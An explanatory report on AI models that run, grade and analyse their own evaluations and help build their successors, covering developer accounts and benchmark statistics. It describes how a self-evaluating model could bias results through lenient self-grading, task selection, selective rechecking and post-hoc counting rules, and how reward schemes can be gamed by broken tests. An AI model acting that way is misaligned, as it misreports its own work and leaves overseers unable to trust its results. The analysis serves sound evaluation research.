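# AI Models That Evaluate Themselves, and the Automation of Model Development

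## The parts of an evaluation and the roles a model can play in it

In an evaluation, someone gives an AI model a set of tasks, collects its outputs and scores them. Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, run evaluations throughout a model's development and publish some of the scores at release. Models can now do much of this work. An agent, which is a model that works in a loop with tools such as a command line and a file editor, can start a test, grade the answers and chart the scores. An evaluation is a self-evaluation when the model being tested also runs, grades or analyses the test. How much to trust a self-evaluation depends on which parts of the work the model did.

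### The parts

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. MATH-500, for example, is a set of 500 math problems with their solutions. Testers often run only some of the tasks, called a benchmark subset, to save time or money.

An evaluation harness is the program that gives tasks to a model, collects its answers and passes them to a grader. One widely used harness is Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body. According to UK AISI's *Tutorial*, an Inspect evaluation has a dataset of tasks, a "solver" that produces an answer to each, and a "scorer" that grades the answers. In the simplest tests, the solver is a single call to the model.

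In harder tests the solver is an agent, which is a model running inside a scaffold, the program that supplies its tools, its memory and the loop in which it acts. Anthropic's coding product Claude Code is a scaffold. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, also from Anthropic, points out that an agent's score measures the model and scaffold together. Lambert's course lecture *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* gives an extreme example. On one task environment from the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a scaffold and 97.1% with one that people had built by hand.

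A reasoning setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers. Inspect offers seven levels, from "none" to "max", and translates them into the settings each developer's models accept. The translations differ by model, according to UK AISI's *Reasoning*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna accepts "none", while GPT-6 Astra always reasons and rejects it. For Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the top three levels all translate to the same setting.

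The grader decides whether an answer is right or good. It can be an answer key, a test program, a person or a model. Keys and test programs are quick, cheap and repeatable, but they can reject a valid answer in an unexpected form. Models can grade free text, but their grades vary from run to run. People are the usual standard for checking the other graders, but they are slow and expensive. Bad grading can outweigh everything else that affects a score. Claude Opus 4.5 initially scored 42% on CORE-Bench. An Anthropic researcher found that the grader was rejecting "96.12" where the key had "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some tasks had a random element that made them impossible to reproduce exactly. With those faults fixed and a less restrictive scaffold, the same model scored 95%.

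In such cases, the researcher relies mainly on the run log, the full record of what the model received, did and answered. The researcher also needs to compare the log with the actual state of the world at the end of the task, because an agent may report in its last message that it booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation.

### Five roles

An evaluation has five jobs: being tested, choosing the tasks, running them, grading the answers and analysing the results. The model under test always has the first job, and it may have any, all or none of the other four. It has at least one of those four in fifteen possible arrangements, and a developer could truthfully describe any of the fifteen as "the model evaluated itself". The table compares three of them with an ordinary test.

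| Arrangement | Chooses tasks | Runs them | Grades | Analyses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test | Person | Person | Answer key | Person |
| Agent launches a fixed test | Person | Tested model | Answer key | Person |
| Free-text test, no grader named | Person | Person | Tested model | Person |
| Agent receives only a goal | Tested model | Tested model | Tested model | Tested model |

An agent that only launches a fixed test with an answer key has little room to affect the score. It might restart a run that is going badly or stop one early, but it doesn't control the tasks or the right answers, and anyone can repeat the run.

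The agent in the bottom row has many ways to bias the evaluation in its own favor, even without intending to. It can pick tasks that it finds easy to set up. When it grades free text, it has to decide borderline cases, where self-preference (a model's tendency to rate its own outputs higher than their quality warrants) can change the result. It also decides which number goes at the top of the summary. Each of these choices may look reasonable, and a reader who sees only the summary cannot correct for any of them.

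The third arrangement is easy to create by accident. UK AISI's *Model Grading* explains how Inspect chooses a model to grade free-text answers. Inspect uses the model that the test's author named or, if there is none, the model that the user assigned to the role of grader. If neither person has specified a model, the model under test grades its own answers, perhaps without the user noticing. Inspect has an option to stop with an error instead.

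When a model grades its own answers, the amount of judgement it has to use varies. In Inspect's worked example for MATH-500, the tested model compares its answer with the one from the key and says whether the two mathematical expressions are equivalent, as 2x+3 and 3+2x are. This takes little judgement. Asking the same model whether its advice to a user was sound, with no reference answer, leaves nearly the whole verdict to its judgement.

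### A constructed example: 100 tasks at two settings

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to test the model it runs on, using 100 of a benchmark's 500 tasks, at low and high reasoning, and to build a page of results. This example and its scores are invented, but the tools for it exist. UK AISI offers a plugin that teaches coding agents to monitor Inspect runs and analyse the results. In July 2026, the programmer Simon Willison announced smevals, a small harness that can generate the results page. His instructions start with telling a coding agent to read the manual and build the test.

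The user has fixed the number of tasks, the two settings and the form of the output. The agent has to decide everything else, and most of the decisions below correspond to an Inspect run setting listed in UK AISI's *Options*.

1. Which model to test. A product may run on several models, and the name that the agent types may belong to an older version or a smaller relative.
2. Which 100 tasks. The first hundred in the file, a random draw and a hand-picked set are different tests. If the file runs topic by topic, the first hundred may be all algebra.
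3. Whether both settings get the same hundred.
4. What surrounds the model: the instructions, the tools and the scaffold, if any.
5. What "low" and "high" send to the model. Inspect translates both into "high" for Mistral's reasoning models, so an agent testing one of those would compare a setting with itself.
6. How many attempts each task gets, and how to combine them. A model that succeeds on 75% of attempts passes all three of three attempts about 42% of the time, and at least one of three about 98% of the time.
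7. How much time, text and money to allow per task. Longer reasoning uses up a shared allowance sooner. Lambert reports that time limits three to five times longer raised GPT-5.2's score on Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, by 6 to 15 points.
8. What to do after a crash: retry the task, and how often, and by the same rule at both settings.
9. How to count a task that ended without an answer.
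10. Who grades, with what instructions, and whether a nearly right answer earns part of the mark.
11. Which grades to check by hand. An agent that rechecks only the answers marked wrong will remove the grader's errors against the model and leave those in its favour.
12. Whether to repeat a run whose result looks odd, and which run to report.
13. What the page shows: the headline, the scale of the charts, the cost, the margin of error, the failures, and how much of this list.

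The ninth decision alone can change the finding. Say that at low reasoning the model gets 78 of the 100 tasks right and 22 wrong. At high reasoning it gets 80 right and 12 wrong, and runs out of time on 8. If the agent counts the unfinished tasks as wrong, the scores are 78% and 80%. If it leaves them out, the second score becomes 80 out of 92, or 87%, and the page shows a gain of nine points where there had been two. Either rule is defensible. A reader needs to know which one the agent used, and would want to know if it chose the rule after seeing the scores. (Chance error comes on top of all this, since another hundred tasks would have given somewhat different numbers.)

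A user can take back much of this discretion with little effort by setting the tasks and counting rules before the run starts. It also helps to separate running the evaluation from grading it. Inspect and smevals both allow this, because the answers are kept in the log and someone else can grade them again later with another grader.

### Which copy of the model does the grading

The tenth decision needs a further distinction, because "the model graded its own answers" can describe several situations. The grader may be the same running instance, with the conversation in which it produced the answer still in its context. It may be another instance of the same model, which sees only the answer in a fresh conversation. It may be a sibling, such as a larger or smaller model from the same developer, or one the developer made by training the original further. Or it may be an unrelated model from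 another company.

The case against having the same instance grade its own work is fairly strong. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that models tended to judge an action as safer or more correct when it appeared in their own earlier turn than when the identical action was presented in a new conversation. Anthropic describes the same leniency in a post on agents that build whole applications, where agents praised their own work even when a person would have called it mediocre. A separate grading agent helped but was still too generous, and the engineer had to compare its verdicts with his own and rewrite its instructions several times before he found its grading reasonable.

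Reviewing in a fresh conversation may not make a model much better at finding errors, even if it makes the model more willing to give a low mark. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, written by Claude Opus 4.6 according to the run logs, and asked several reviewers to find them. On a measure that combines missed errors with false alarms, Opus 4.6 scored 28.6% in a fresh session and 27.1% in the original one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Pairing reviewers helped more. A fresh-session review by Opus 4.6 and a review by another company's model together caught 56.7% of the errors, while two fresh-session reviews by Opus 4.6 caught 42.7%.

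That gain in Song's data may come from the outside reviewer's skill rather than its independence. Two reviews by the strongest outside model did about as well as the mixed pair, and a small outside model did no better than the original. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) has a related result. In its tests, one model answers, a reviewer accepts or rejects the answer, and the first model revises. Self-review caught errors at the highest rate of any arrangement, but it also rejected 35% of the answers that were already correct, and accuracy did not rise significantly. Only a reviewer from another model family produced a significant gain. So a self-grader can be too harsh as well as too lenient, and the number of errors it catches is a poor measure of its usefulness.

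Siblings probably fall somewhere in between. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied a related problem, in which a model judges smaller models that learned from its own outputs or those of a relative. The judges favoured these smaller models in most pairings, and the bias tended to be larger when the relation was closer. The models in that study are old, and it only indirectly tests how a model grades its sibling.

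Models from different companies can still make the same mistakes. Song cites Kim and colleagues (2025), who analyzed over 350 models and found that, on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

### Confidence in an answer

A model can also state how confident it is in an answer. For example, a model asked for the capital of Australia may answer "Canberra" and add that it is 95% sure. Testers can also read a confidence from the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next words. Willison describes a project that gave various models points on the globe and asked whether each point was land or water. Where the probabilities of the two words were available, the project used their relative size as the model's confidence, and plotting these values produced a recognisable world map.

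That procedure doesn't check the answers, so an evaluation begins only when someone compares them with a reference, such as an atlas. The evaluation can then measure, for example, whether about 80% of the answers that a model gives with 80% confidence are right. The distinction between evaluating answers and stating confidence in them is less clear when a model grades its own free text without a reference answer. A verdict of "correct" then carries little more information than the model's stated confidence would have, although it will look like a grade on a results page.

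### Where evaluation sits in model development

Developers build a model in a repeating cycle. They assemble data, train on it, test the saved versions that training produces, try to work out why the scores changed, and make the next change. According to Lambert, developers use benchmark scores to choose the mix of training data, the training settings and the version to release, and a laboratory typically tries to raise its scores on about fifty priority tests.

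The same test can serve different purposes in that cycle. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, distinguish checking that a change has broken nothing, ranking models against one another, and measuring what a model can do. For the first purpose, the level of a score hardly matters, because a 20-point drop after a change of data means something is wrong whatever the starting point was. A lenient grader may therefore do no harm if it stays equally lenient. In a self-evaluation, its leniency may change, because each new version of the model is also a new grader, so a higher score can come from better answers or more lenient grading. Keeping one grader fixed across versions removes that ambiguity.

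Diagnosis gives a model the most influence, and it is also where developers most want help. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* points out that a falling score on a large coding test does not usually show whether the model misread vague instructions, skipped its checks or invented a command. Someone has to read the logs to find out, which can run to thousands of pages, and developers already report giving some of that reading to models. If a model's explanation of its own failure is mistaken, its developers will fix the wrong thing and train the next version on the result.

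## Developers' accounts of models that helped evaluate and build themselves

No developer seems to have published a real case of a model running part of a benchmark on itself at several reasoning settings and then building the results page. Launch posts from 2026 describe the parts of that job separately. In one, a model trains and tests a new version of itself. In another, a model searches the logs of its own sessions and helps a data scientist chart the data.

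The closest to a complete example is a demonstration by Thinking Machines, an AI company that released a model called Inkling in July 2026. The company offers a service for fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further for a narrower purpose. To demonstrate it, staff asked Inkling to fine-tune itself to write without the letter "e". Inkling wrote the training job and the scoring rule, ran 96 training steps, evaluated the result and reported a pass after about 27 minutes. It then submitted the new version to replace itself.

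Under the scoring rule in the published code, an answer that contains an "e" gets 0 and any other answer gets 10. The code also includes an instruction to write long, natural, grammatical answers, but the rule checks none of that, so an empty answer would get 10. The published log shows that the objective improved but contains no scores from before or after. Applying the rule takes no judgement, so Inkling had no chance to be lenient with its successor's answers. Inkling's judgement went into writing the rule, so a person would need to check the rule itself, and Thinking Machines doesn't mention whether anyone did.

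The same post has a chart of Inkling's benchmark scores at different levels of reasoning effort. Thinking Machines doesn't say that Inkling helped make the chart.

### Debugging, deployment and diagnosis

In *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (February 2026), OpenAI said the new coding model was its first that was "instrumental in creating itself". It reported that early versions had helped to debug the model's training, manage its deployment and diagnose its test results.

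Researchers used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to monitor the training run and track patterns in it. The agent also proposed fixes and built applications that let researchers see how the new model behaved differently from earlier ones. Engineers used it to find bugs in how the product assembled the model's input text, and to work out why the system so rarely reused stored computation. During the launch, the model also adjusted the number of chips in use as traffic rose and fell.

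The examples of diagnosis are closer to self-evaluation. During early testing with users, a researcher wanted to know how much more work GPT-5.3-Codex was getting done per turn. The model wrote several simple text-pattern searches to estimate how often it asked for clarification, how often users responded positively or negatively, and how far each task progressed. It ran the searches over all the session logs and wrote a report concluding that users were happier and that it made more progress per turn with fewer clarifying questions.

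In this case the model designed the measure, did the grading and drew the conclusion about its own work. Pattern searches are easier to check than the model's opinion, because anyone can read them and run them again, but they are crude. A search for thanks would count "thanks, but it still crashes" as praise, and a drop in clarifying questions may mean that a model understands its users better or that it guesses more. Someone would have to read a sample of the sessions to find out, and OpenAI doesn't report that anyone did.

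The same tests produced many counterintuitive results. A data scientist worked with the model to build new data pipelines and richer charts than the company's usual tools allowed. The model then summarised the main findings from thousands of data points in under three minutes. This work comes close to building a results page. OpenAI does not report the summary's accuracy.

A sceptic can object that most of this is ordinary software work. Engineers read logs, fix bugs and adjust server capacity on any large system. A model that does these jobs for its own training run hasn't built itself, any more than a computer that runs chip-design software has designed its successor. OpenAI's wording supports this reading, because the company credits the recent improvements to research projects "spanning months or years across all of OpenAI", which Codex sped up. The company also often writes only "Codex",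 the name of a product that has run on several models, so earlier models may have done some of the work.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a report published in June 2026, argues that ideas on the scale of the Transformer, the design behind current leading language models, arrive years apart. In between, developers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. If that is most of the work, a model that can do it matters a good deal, even if it never has an important idea of its own.

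In July 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol, then its flagship model, had post-trained a smaller sibling called Luna. Post-training follows the initial training on large amounts of data and shapes a model's skills and behaviour. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, a researcher gave Sol a short prompt telling it to find the right training configurations, choose suitable chips, launch the training script and check that everything was running correctly. An OpenAI researcher commented that a team of senior researchers might previously have worked on such a task. Another employee, Jason Liu, then explained that most of the configuration already existed from Sol's own post-training. Sol had adapted it to the smaller model and run the job, which would otherwise have taken two researchers perhaps an extra two weeks. Liu's account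 describes a real saving of labour, but a much smaller achievement than inventing a way to train a model.

The firmest results in OpenAI's accounts concern the cost of running a model. *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) reports that Sol rewrote its production kernels, the programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on the chips, and that this and Sol's other work on kernels cut the cost of serving the model by 20%.

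Sol also improved its own draft model, a small, fast model that guesses the next few words. The main model checks the guesses all at once, which saves time when they are good. Sol designed and ran hundreds of experiments on the draft model's size and structure, then launched its training and intervened when hardware failed or the training became unstable. OpenAI reports an efficiency gain of more than 15%.

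These cost and timing figures are better evidence than a report on user happiness because they don't depend on Sol's assessment of its own work. The main model checks every guess the draft model makes, so a bad draft model should make the answers slower rather than worse. Kernels are riskier, since a fast one can be subtly wrong, and OpenAI says it has invested heavily in tools that check their correctness. It doesn't say how many of the hundreds of experiments failed, or what its engineers would have achieved in the same months without Sol.

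### Loops that run without a person

In those examples, a person usually asked for something and received a result. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, describes a longer process in its launch post for M2.7. The company asked M2.7 to improve "a model's" programming performance by changing the scaffold around that model, and left M2.7 to work alone for more than 100 rounds.

In each round, M2.7 read the records of failed tasks to see what had gone wrong, planned a change, edited the scaffold's code, and ran the evaluations again. It then compared the new results with the old ones and either kept the change or reverted it.

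According to MiniMax, M2.7 made three kinds of improvement. It searched for the best combination of sampling parameters, which control how random a model's word choices are and how strongly repetition is penalized. It also wrote more specific instructions for doing the work and added a check that detects when an agent is stuck in a loop. MiniMax reports that these changes improved performance on its internal evaluation sets by 30%.

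All three changes were to what surrounds the model, and its weights (the numbers that training sets) stayed the same. MiniMax's term "self-evolution" is therefore generous. The model being improved may not have been M2.7, since the company writes only of "a model". The gain could still be useful, because people always use a model through some scaffold.

The size of the gain is unclear. MiniMax doesn't give the starting score, so a 30% improvement might mean a rise from 40% to 52% or from 40% to 70%. It also doesn't give the number of tasks, the number of attempts at each, the grader, or how many changes M2.7 reverted. It doesn't mention a holdout set, meaning tasks kept out of the whole process for a final check. Without one, some of the gain may be luck, because a hundred rounds of keeping whatever scores higher on the same tasks will also keep some changes that scored higher by chance.

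It is also unclear who wrote the test. Just before this example, MiniMax says its internal agent system collects feedback and builds evaluation sets for internal tasks on its own. If M2.7 ran the loop on such sets, models chose the tasks as well as the changes.

MiniMax also reports testing M2.7 in three 24-hour runs on 22 machine learning competitions from MLE Bench Lite, an OpenAI benchmark. After each round, the agent wrote itself a note, criticised its own results and used the criticism to plan the next round. It won medals in an average of 66.6% of the competitions, compared with 75.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 71.2% for GPT-5.4. In its best run, it won 15 medals out of 22, or 68%. These results are much easier to interpret than the 30%, but MiniMax gives no score for the same agent without self-criticism, which would be needed to measure how much the self-criticism helped.

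Ornith (2026) describes a loop that does reach the weights. For its Ornith-1.5 models, the model under training proposes new tasks, builds a scaffold for each and attempts to solve them, and the training rewards it for all three. The reward for proposing a task is a product of three numbers:

reward = validity × difficulty × novelty

Validity runs from 0 to 1 and depends on checks that the task makes sense and that its test works. Difficulty depends on p, the share of the model's own attempts that succeed. It equals exp(−(p − 0.2)² / 2σ²), which is highest when the model solves the task one time in five and falls on either side at a rate determined by σ. Novelty is 1 minus the task's similarity to the most similar earlier task. The three are multiplied, so a zero on any of them makes the reward zero.

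A broken test looks much like a hard task because most attempts fail in both cases. Without the validity term, the model could earn rewards for writing tests that reject good answers. Ornith's checks include running solutions that are very probably right, which should pass, and solutions that are clearly wrong, which should fail. But a task the model has just invented has no outside answer key. If the checks rely on the model's own confidence to identify the probably right solutions, they will miss any error that the solution and the test share. The finished models' benchmark scores, such as 86.1% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 for the largest, don't show how often this happens, because they measure the whole training recipe.

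### Figures for use and for ability

By mid-2026, developers were also publishing numbers on how much their staff relied on models. *GPT‑5.6* (2026), OpenAI's launch post of July 9, reports that the share of the company's research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Internal use of agents, measured in tokens (the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes), had grown about 22-fold.

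The first figure is hard to interpret without the starting share. A share that grew 100-fold must have started at 1% or less, but it could have risen from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%. Token counts also rise when agents reason for longer, work in parallel or retry a failed job, whether or not the research benefits. OpenAI cautions that the figures "do not measure research progress on their own".

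To measure ability more directly, OpenAI built tests from real AI research tasks and combined them into an "RSI Index". RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, the idea of an AI system that builds a better successor, which then builds a better one. The launch post gives the index and four scores for each model.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
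| Internal Research Debugging | 68.3% | 67.8% | 50.8% | 50.0% |
| KernelGen 1P | 61.1% | 49.2% | 22.4% | 29.3% |
| NanoGPT | 9.69% | 14.5% | 1.66% | 2.65% |
| PostTrainBench Lite | 50.3% | 51.5% | 29.6% | 38.8% |
| RSI Index | 57.9% | 56.3% | 41.9% | 41.7% |

Judging by their names and OpenAI's description of the suite, the tests cover debugging research systems, writing kernels, improving a training recipe and improving another model. Sol beat GPT-5.5 on all four by 7 to 32 points, a fairly clear improvement.

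The size of the change is less clear, because OpenAI doesn't explain how it calculates the index. The index isn't the average of the four scores, which is 47.3% for Sol and 30.2% for GPT-5.5, and no weighted average of them reproduces it for all four models. Luna, for example, scores 0.8 points higher than GPT-5.5 on debugging and up to 9.2 points lower on the other three tests, yet has the higher index. OpenAI must have included other tests or adjusted the scores before combining them. It also gives no margins of error, which would help to explain why Terra, the cheaper model, scores higher than Sol on two of the four tests.

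Nor can outsiders follow the index over time. The launch page for OpenAI's next flagship, *GPT-6 Astra*, has no self-improvement scores in its tables.

OpenAI also assesses self-improvement in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) has a section on it, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that the company rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" and GPT-6.2 Sol lower. Because a high rating in a system card is a warning about risk, OpenAI has less reason to exaggerate a model's ability there than in a launch post, and may have some reason to understate it.

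Anthropic's report relies on counts of the code merged into the company's codebase. As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of that code, up from a low single-digit percentage before Claude Code came out in February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

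Anthropic repeats one test with every new model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3-fold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. Anthropic points out that the size of the speedup depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. The result does not mean that real training runs will become 52 times faster. But it is much stronger evidence for comparing one generation with the next than the token counts or the lines of code, because the task, the checks and the timing stay the same from model to model and don't depend on Claude's opinion.

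### Claude's verdicts on Claude's work

Two other measures in Anthropic's report depend on Claude's judgment. One is the success rate of Claude Code sessions. A Claude model reads each session and counts it as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. On the most open-ended tasks, the rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months.

This is a large-scale self-evaluation, and the number could rise for reasons other than better work. Anthropic doesn't say which version of Claude did the judging or whether it used the same one throughout, and a newer judge might be more lenient. Users who trust the agent more may check its work less and correct it less. The mix of tasks also changes, which Anthropic mentions as a cause of short-term swings. A 50-point rise is probably too large for these effects to explain entirely, but they make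 the exact figure doubtful.

The other measure concerns research judgement. Anthropic collected 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, for instance while investigating why a training run kept crashing. It showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had suggested the better step. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of the comparisons and Mythos Preview won 64%.

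Anthropic chose moments where the researcher had made a mistake, so the 64% figure doesn't show that the model has better judgement than its researchers. The company acknowledges this and uses the researcher's choice only as a fixed baseline for comparing models. With 129 cases, chance typically shifts each percentage by about four points, so the 13-point gain is probably real but could be considerably smaller or larger.

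To check whether the judge was biased toward Claude's suggestions, Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments where the researcher's next step had been strong. The models won only about 20% of those comparisons, so the judge didn't always side with Claude. It could still have a mild bias, because impartial experts might have preferred the models' suggestions in, say, only 10% of those cases. Anthropic doesn't report having people judge any of the same pairs.

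Even so, few developers have published a check of this kind. Anthropic is less careful in reporting on its automated code reviewer, a Claude model that reads every proposed change to the company's code. It found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Anthropic gives no figure for false alarms, which matters because reviewers that catch many errors can also reject a lot of good work.

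### How often it fails, and what would have happened otherwise

These accounts are good evidence that specific events happened, such as Sol launching Luna's post-training and M2.7 editing a scaffold for a hundred rounds. Many employees would know if their company had invented such a story, and the more specific accounts come with prompts, code or logs. One success also refutes a claim that models can't do a task at all.

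Showing how reliably models do this work takes much more evidence than showing that they do it, and developers publish little about failures. Anthropic's 76% is one of the few published success rates, and it implies that about a quarter of the hardest sessions didn't clearly succeed. The same report quotes an employee who describes days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why". OpenAI doesn't say how often Codex misdiagnosed a fault in the training run or sent engineers after the wrong cause.

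The other thing missing is a comparison with what people would have done without the model. Liu attempts one by estimating that the work would have taken two researchers two weeks. At Anthropic, Claude made over 800 fixes in April 2026 that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic presents this as work that nobody would otherwise have done, so the company didn't save four years of labour. It gained a system with fewer errors, a benefit that is harder to quantify.

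Employees' estimates of their productivity are lower than the code counts suggest. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as with no AI model. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because the evaluation group METR has shown that developers can overestimate how much AI speeds them up. Unlike a launch post, an independent trial can make a controlled comparison by giving similar work to people with and without the model.

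People have drawn opposite conclusions from the same evidence. Jack Clark, who co-wrote Anthropic's report, told Axios in *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) that the report contains signs that AI progress will speed up in the coming years. Scientific American quotes Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, who wrote that the big AI companies were all jumping on a "hype train". The evidence supports Clark on coding and well-defined experiments. It is much weaker evidence about the pace of AI progress as a whole, which also depends on computing power and on choosing the right experiments. Anthropic itself reports that human code review has become a bottleneck now that Claude writes so much of the code.

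In its Risk Report, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a less capable Anthropic model automating research and development. METR assessed this argument in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026, and Anthropic gave it non-public material for the review. METR concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support the claim.

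## What a run on part of a benchmark can show

Running a whole benchmark can be expensive, so an agent that tests its own model often runs only part of it. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports that one run on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, cost a median of $163, and the most expensive cost $1,600. Developers' own figures can rest on even fewer cases, such as the 22 competitions in MiniMax's trial of M2.7. A score from so few tasks contains chance error, whose likely size is easy to calculate as a margin of error. The score may also be biased by how someone chose the tasks or the result to report, and the margin of error doesn't account for that bias.

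### The margin of error of one score

Suppose a model passes 60 of 100 tasks drawn at random from a benchmark of 500. The standard error of a pass rate is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share of tasks passed and n is the number of tasks. Here it is √(0.6 × 0.4/100) = 0.049, or 4.9 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, about ±9.6 points, so it runs from roughly 50% to 70%. Because n is under a square root, halving the error takes four times as many tasks.

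In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, treats the tasks in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger, imaginary pool of similar tasks. The formula measures uncertainty about the model's pass rate on that pool. Some users only want to know what the model would have scored on the full 500 tasks. That is an easier problem, since a fifth of the work is already done. The standard error then shrinks by a factor of

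√((N − n)/(N − 1))

where N is the size of the full benchmark. For 100 tasks out of 500 the factor is 0.895, which brings the standard error down to 4.4 points and the interval to about ±8.6. If the model runs all 500, the factor is zero. The correction treats the result on each task as fixed, however. A model that passes a task today may fail it tomorrow, so even two runs of the full 500 will usually give different scores.

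Published margins of error are often too small, and some results have none. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% below their proper size. One common cause is that tasks come in groups. The reading test DROP has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may get all the questions about it wrong. Miller found that the simple formula gave Anthropic's models a standard error of 0.44 points on DROP, while one that treated each passage as a unit gave 1.34. The same thing can happen in a coding benchmark with many tasks from the same few projects.

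### More attempts or more tasks

An agent with budget left over might run the same 100 tasks again and average the results. This helps, but less than running new tasks. Miller separates two sources of chance error. Tasks differ in difficulty, so another hundred would have given another score. The model's answers also vary from one attempt to the next. With K attempts at each task, the variance (the square of the standard error) is

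(V_tasks + V_answers/K)/n

Extra attempts at the same tasks reduce only the second term. In Miller's worked example, the model's chance of passing is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the tasks, which makes V_tasks 1/12 and V_answers 1/6. One attempt at each of 100 tasks then gives a standard error of 5.0 points. Four attempts at each task reduce it to 3.5, while one attempt at each of 400 different tasks reduces it to 2.5. No number of attempts at the original 100 tasks would bring it below 2.9.

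An agent's code can easily treat all 400 attempts as separate tasks when applying the simple formula. The results page will then show a margin of 2.5 points instead of the correct 3.5.

The spread between repeated runs has the same limitation. Lambert gives measurements from the development of the Olmo 3 models, based on three runs of each of 14 models. Scores typically moved by 1.5 points on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and by 0.25 points on MATH. On AIME 24, a mathematics competition, they moved by only about half a point, because each score averaged 32 attempts per problem. But AIME 24 has just 30 problems, and if their difficulty varies as much as in Miller's example, a different set of 30 could easily move the score by five points. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, criticises the creators of Terminal-Bench for basing their error margins only on variation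 between runs.

### Comparing two settings on the same tasks

Most users are more interested in a comparison, such as between two reasoning settings, than in a single score. Suppose a model passes 60 of the 100 tasks with low reasoning and 66 of the same 100 with high reasoning. The four possible outcomes for a task are as follows.

| | High passes | High fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Low passes** | 54 | 6 |
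| **Low fails** | 12 | 28 |

The 82 tasks on which the settings agree say nothing about which is better. The evidence is in the other 18, of which high reasoning won 12 and low reasoning 6. The standard error of the difference is

√((s − d²)/n)

where s is the share of tasks on which the settings disagree (0.18) and d is the difference (0.06). It comes to 4.2 points, so the 95% interval runs from about −2 to +14. Eighteen tosses of a fair coin would split 12 to 6 or more unevenly about 24% of the time. High reasoning may well be better, but these results could easily be luck.

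Running both settings on the same hundred tasks has already made the comparison a good deal more precise. If each setting had run on its own random hundred, the standard error of the difference would have been 6.8 points. An agent that draws a new subset for each setting therefore loses much of the information it could have gotten from the same number of runs.

Miller also gives a formula for the number of tasks needed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference d at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs about

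(1.96 + 0.84)² × (s − d²)/d²

tasks. The 1.96 guards against false alarms and the 0.84 against misses. With the same pattern of disagreement, detecting the six-point gain takes about 380 tasks. A user who needs that many might as well run all 500. With 100 tasks, the chance of detecting it is only about 30%, so most such tests would find "no significant difference" even though high reasoning really was six points better. A two-point gain, like the one between 78% and 80% in the earlier constructed example, would take about 3,500 tasks at the same rate of disagreement.

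Readers often see only the two scores, without the table of agreements, but they can still estimate the standard error of the difference. Wang, who works at Meta, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that on most benchmarks, the standard error of a paired difference is close to that of a single score. For two models near 50% on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the standard error is 2.2 points, so a gap of less than about four points could be due to chance.

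Repeated attempts reduce the error in a comparison between models more than the error in a single score. Similar models find the same tasks hard, so much of the error from the choice of tasks cancels out, and most of what remains comes from variation in the models' answers. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that two typical models must differ by about 11 points to reach significance in an unpaired test, 8 in a paired test, and only 2 to 4 in a paired test that averages many answers to each problem. The advantage may be smaller when comparing reasoning settings if the extra reasoning helps a lot on some kinds of task and hurts on others.

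The agent can also run one setting twice and see how far the two scores differ, which requires no formula. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for these calculations, warns that the same model's scores can differ by more than the published gap between two models.

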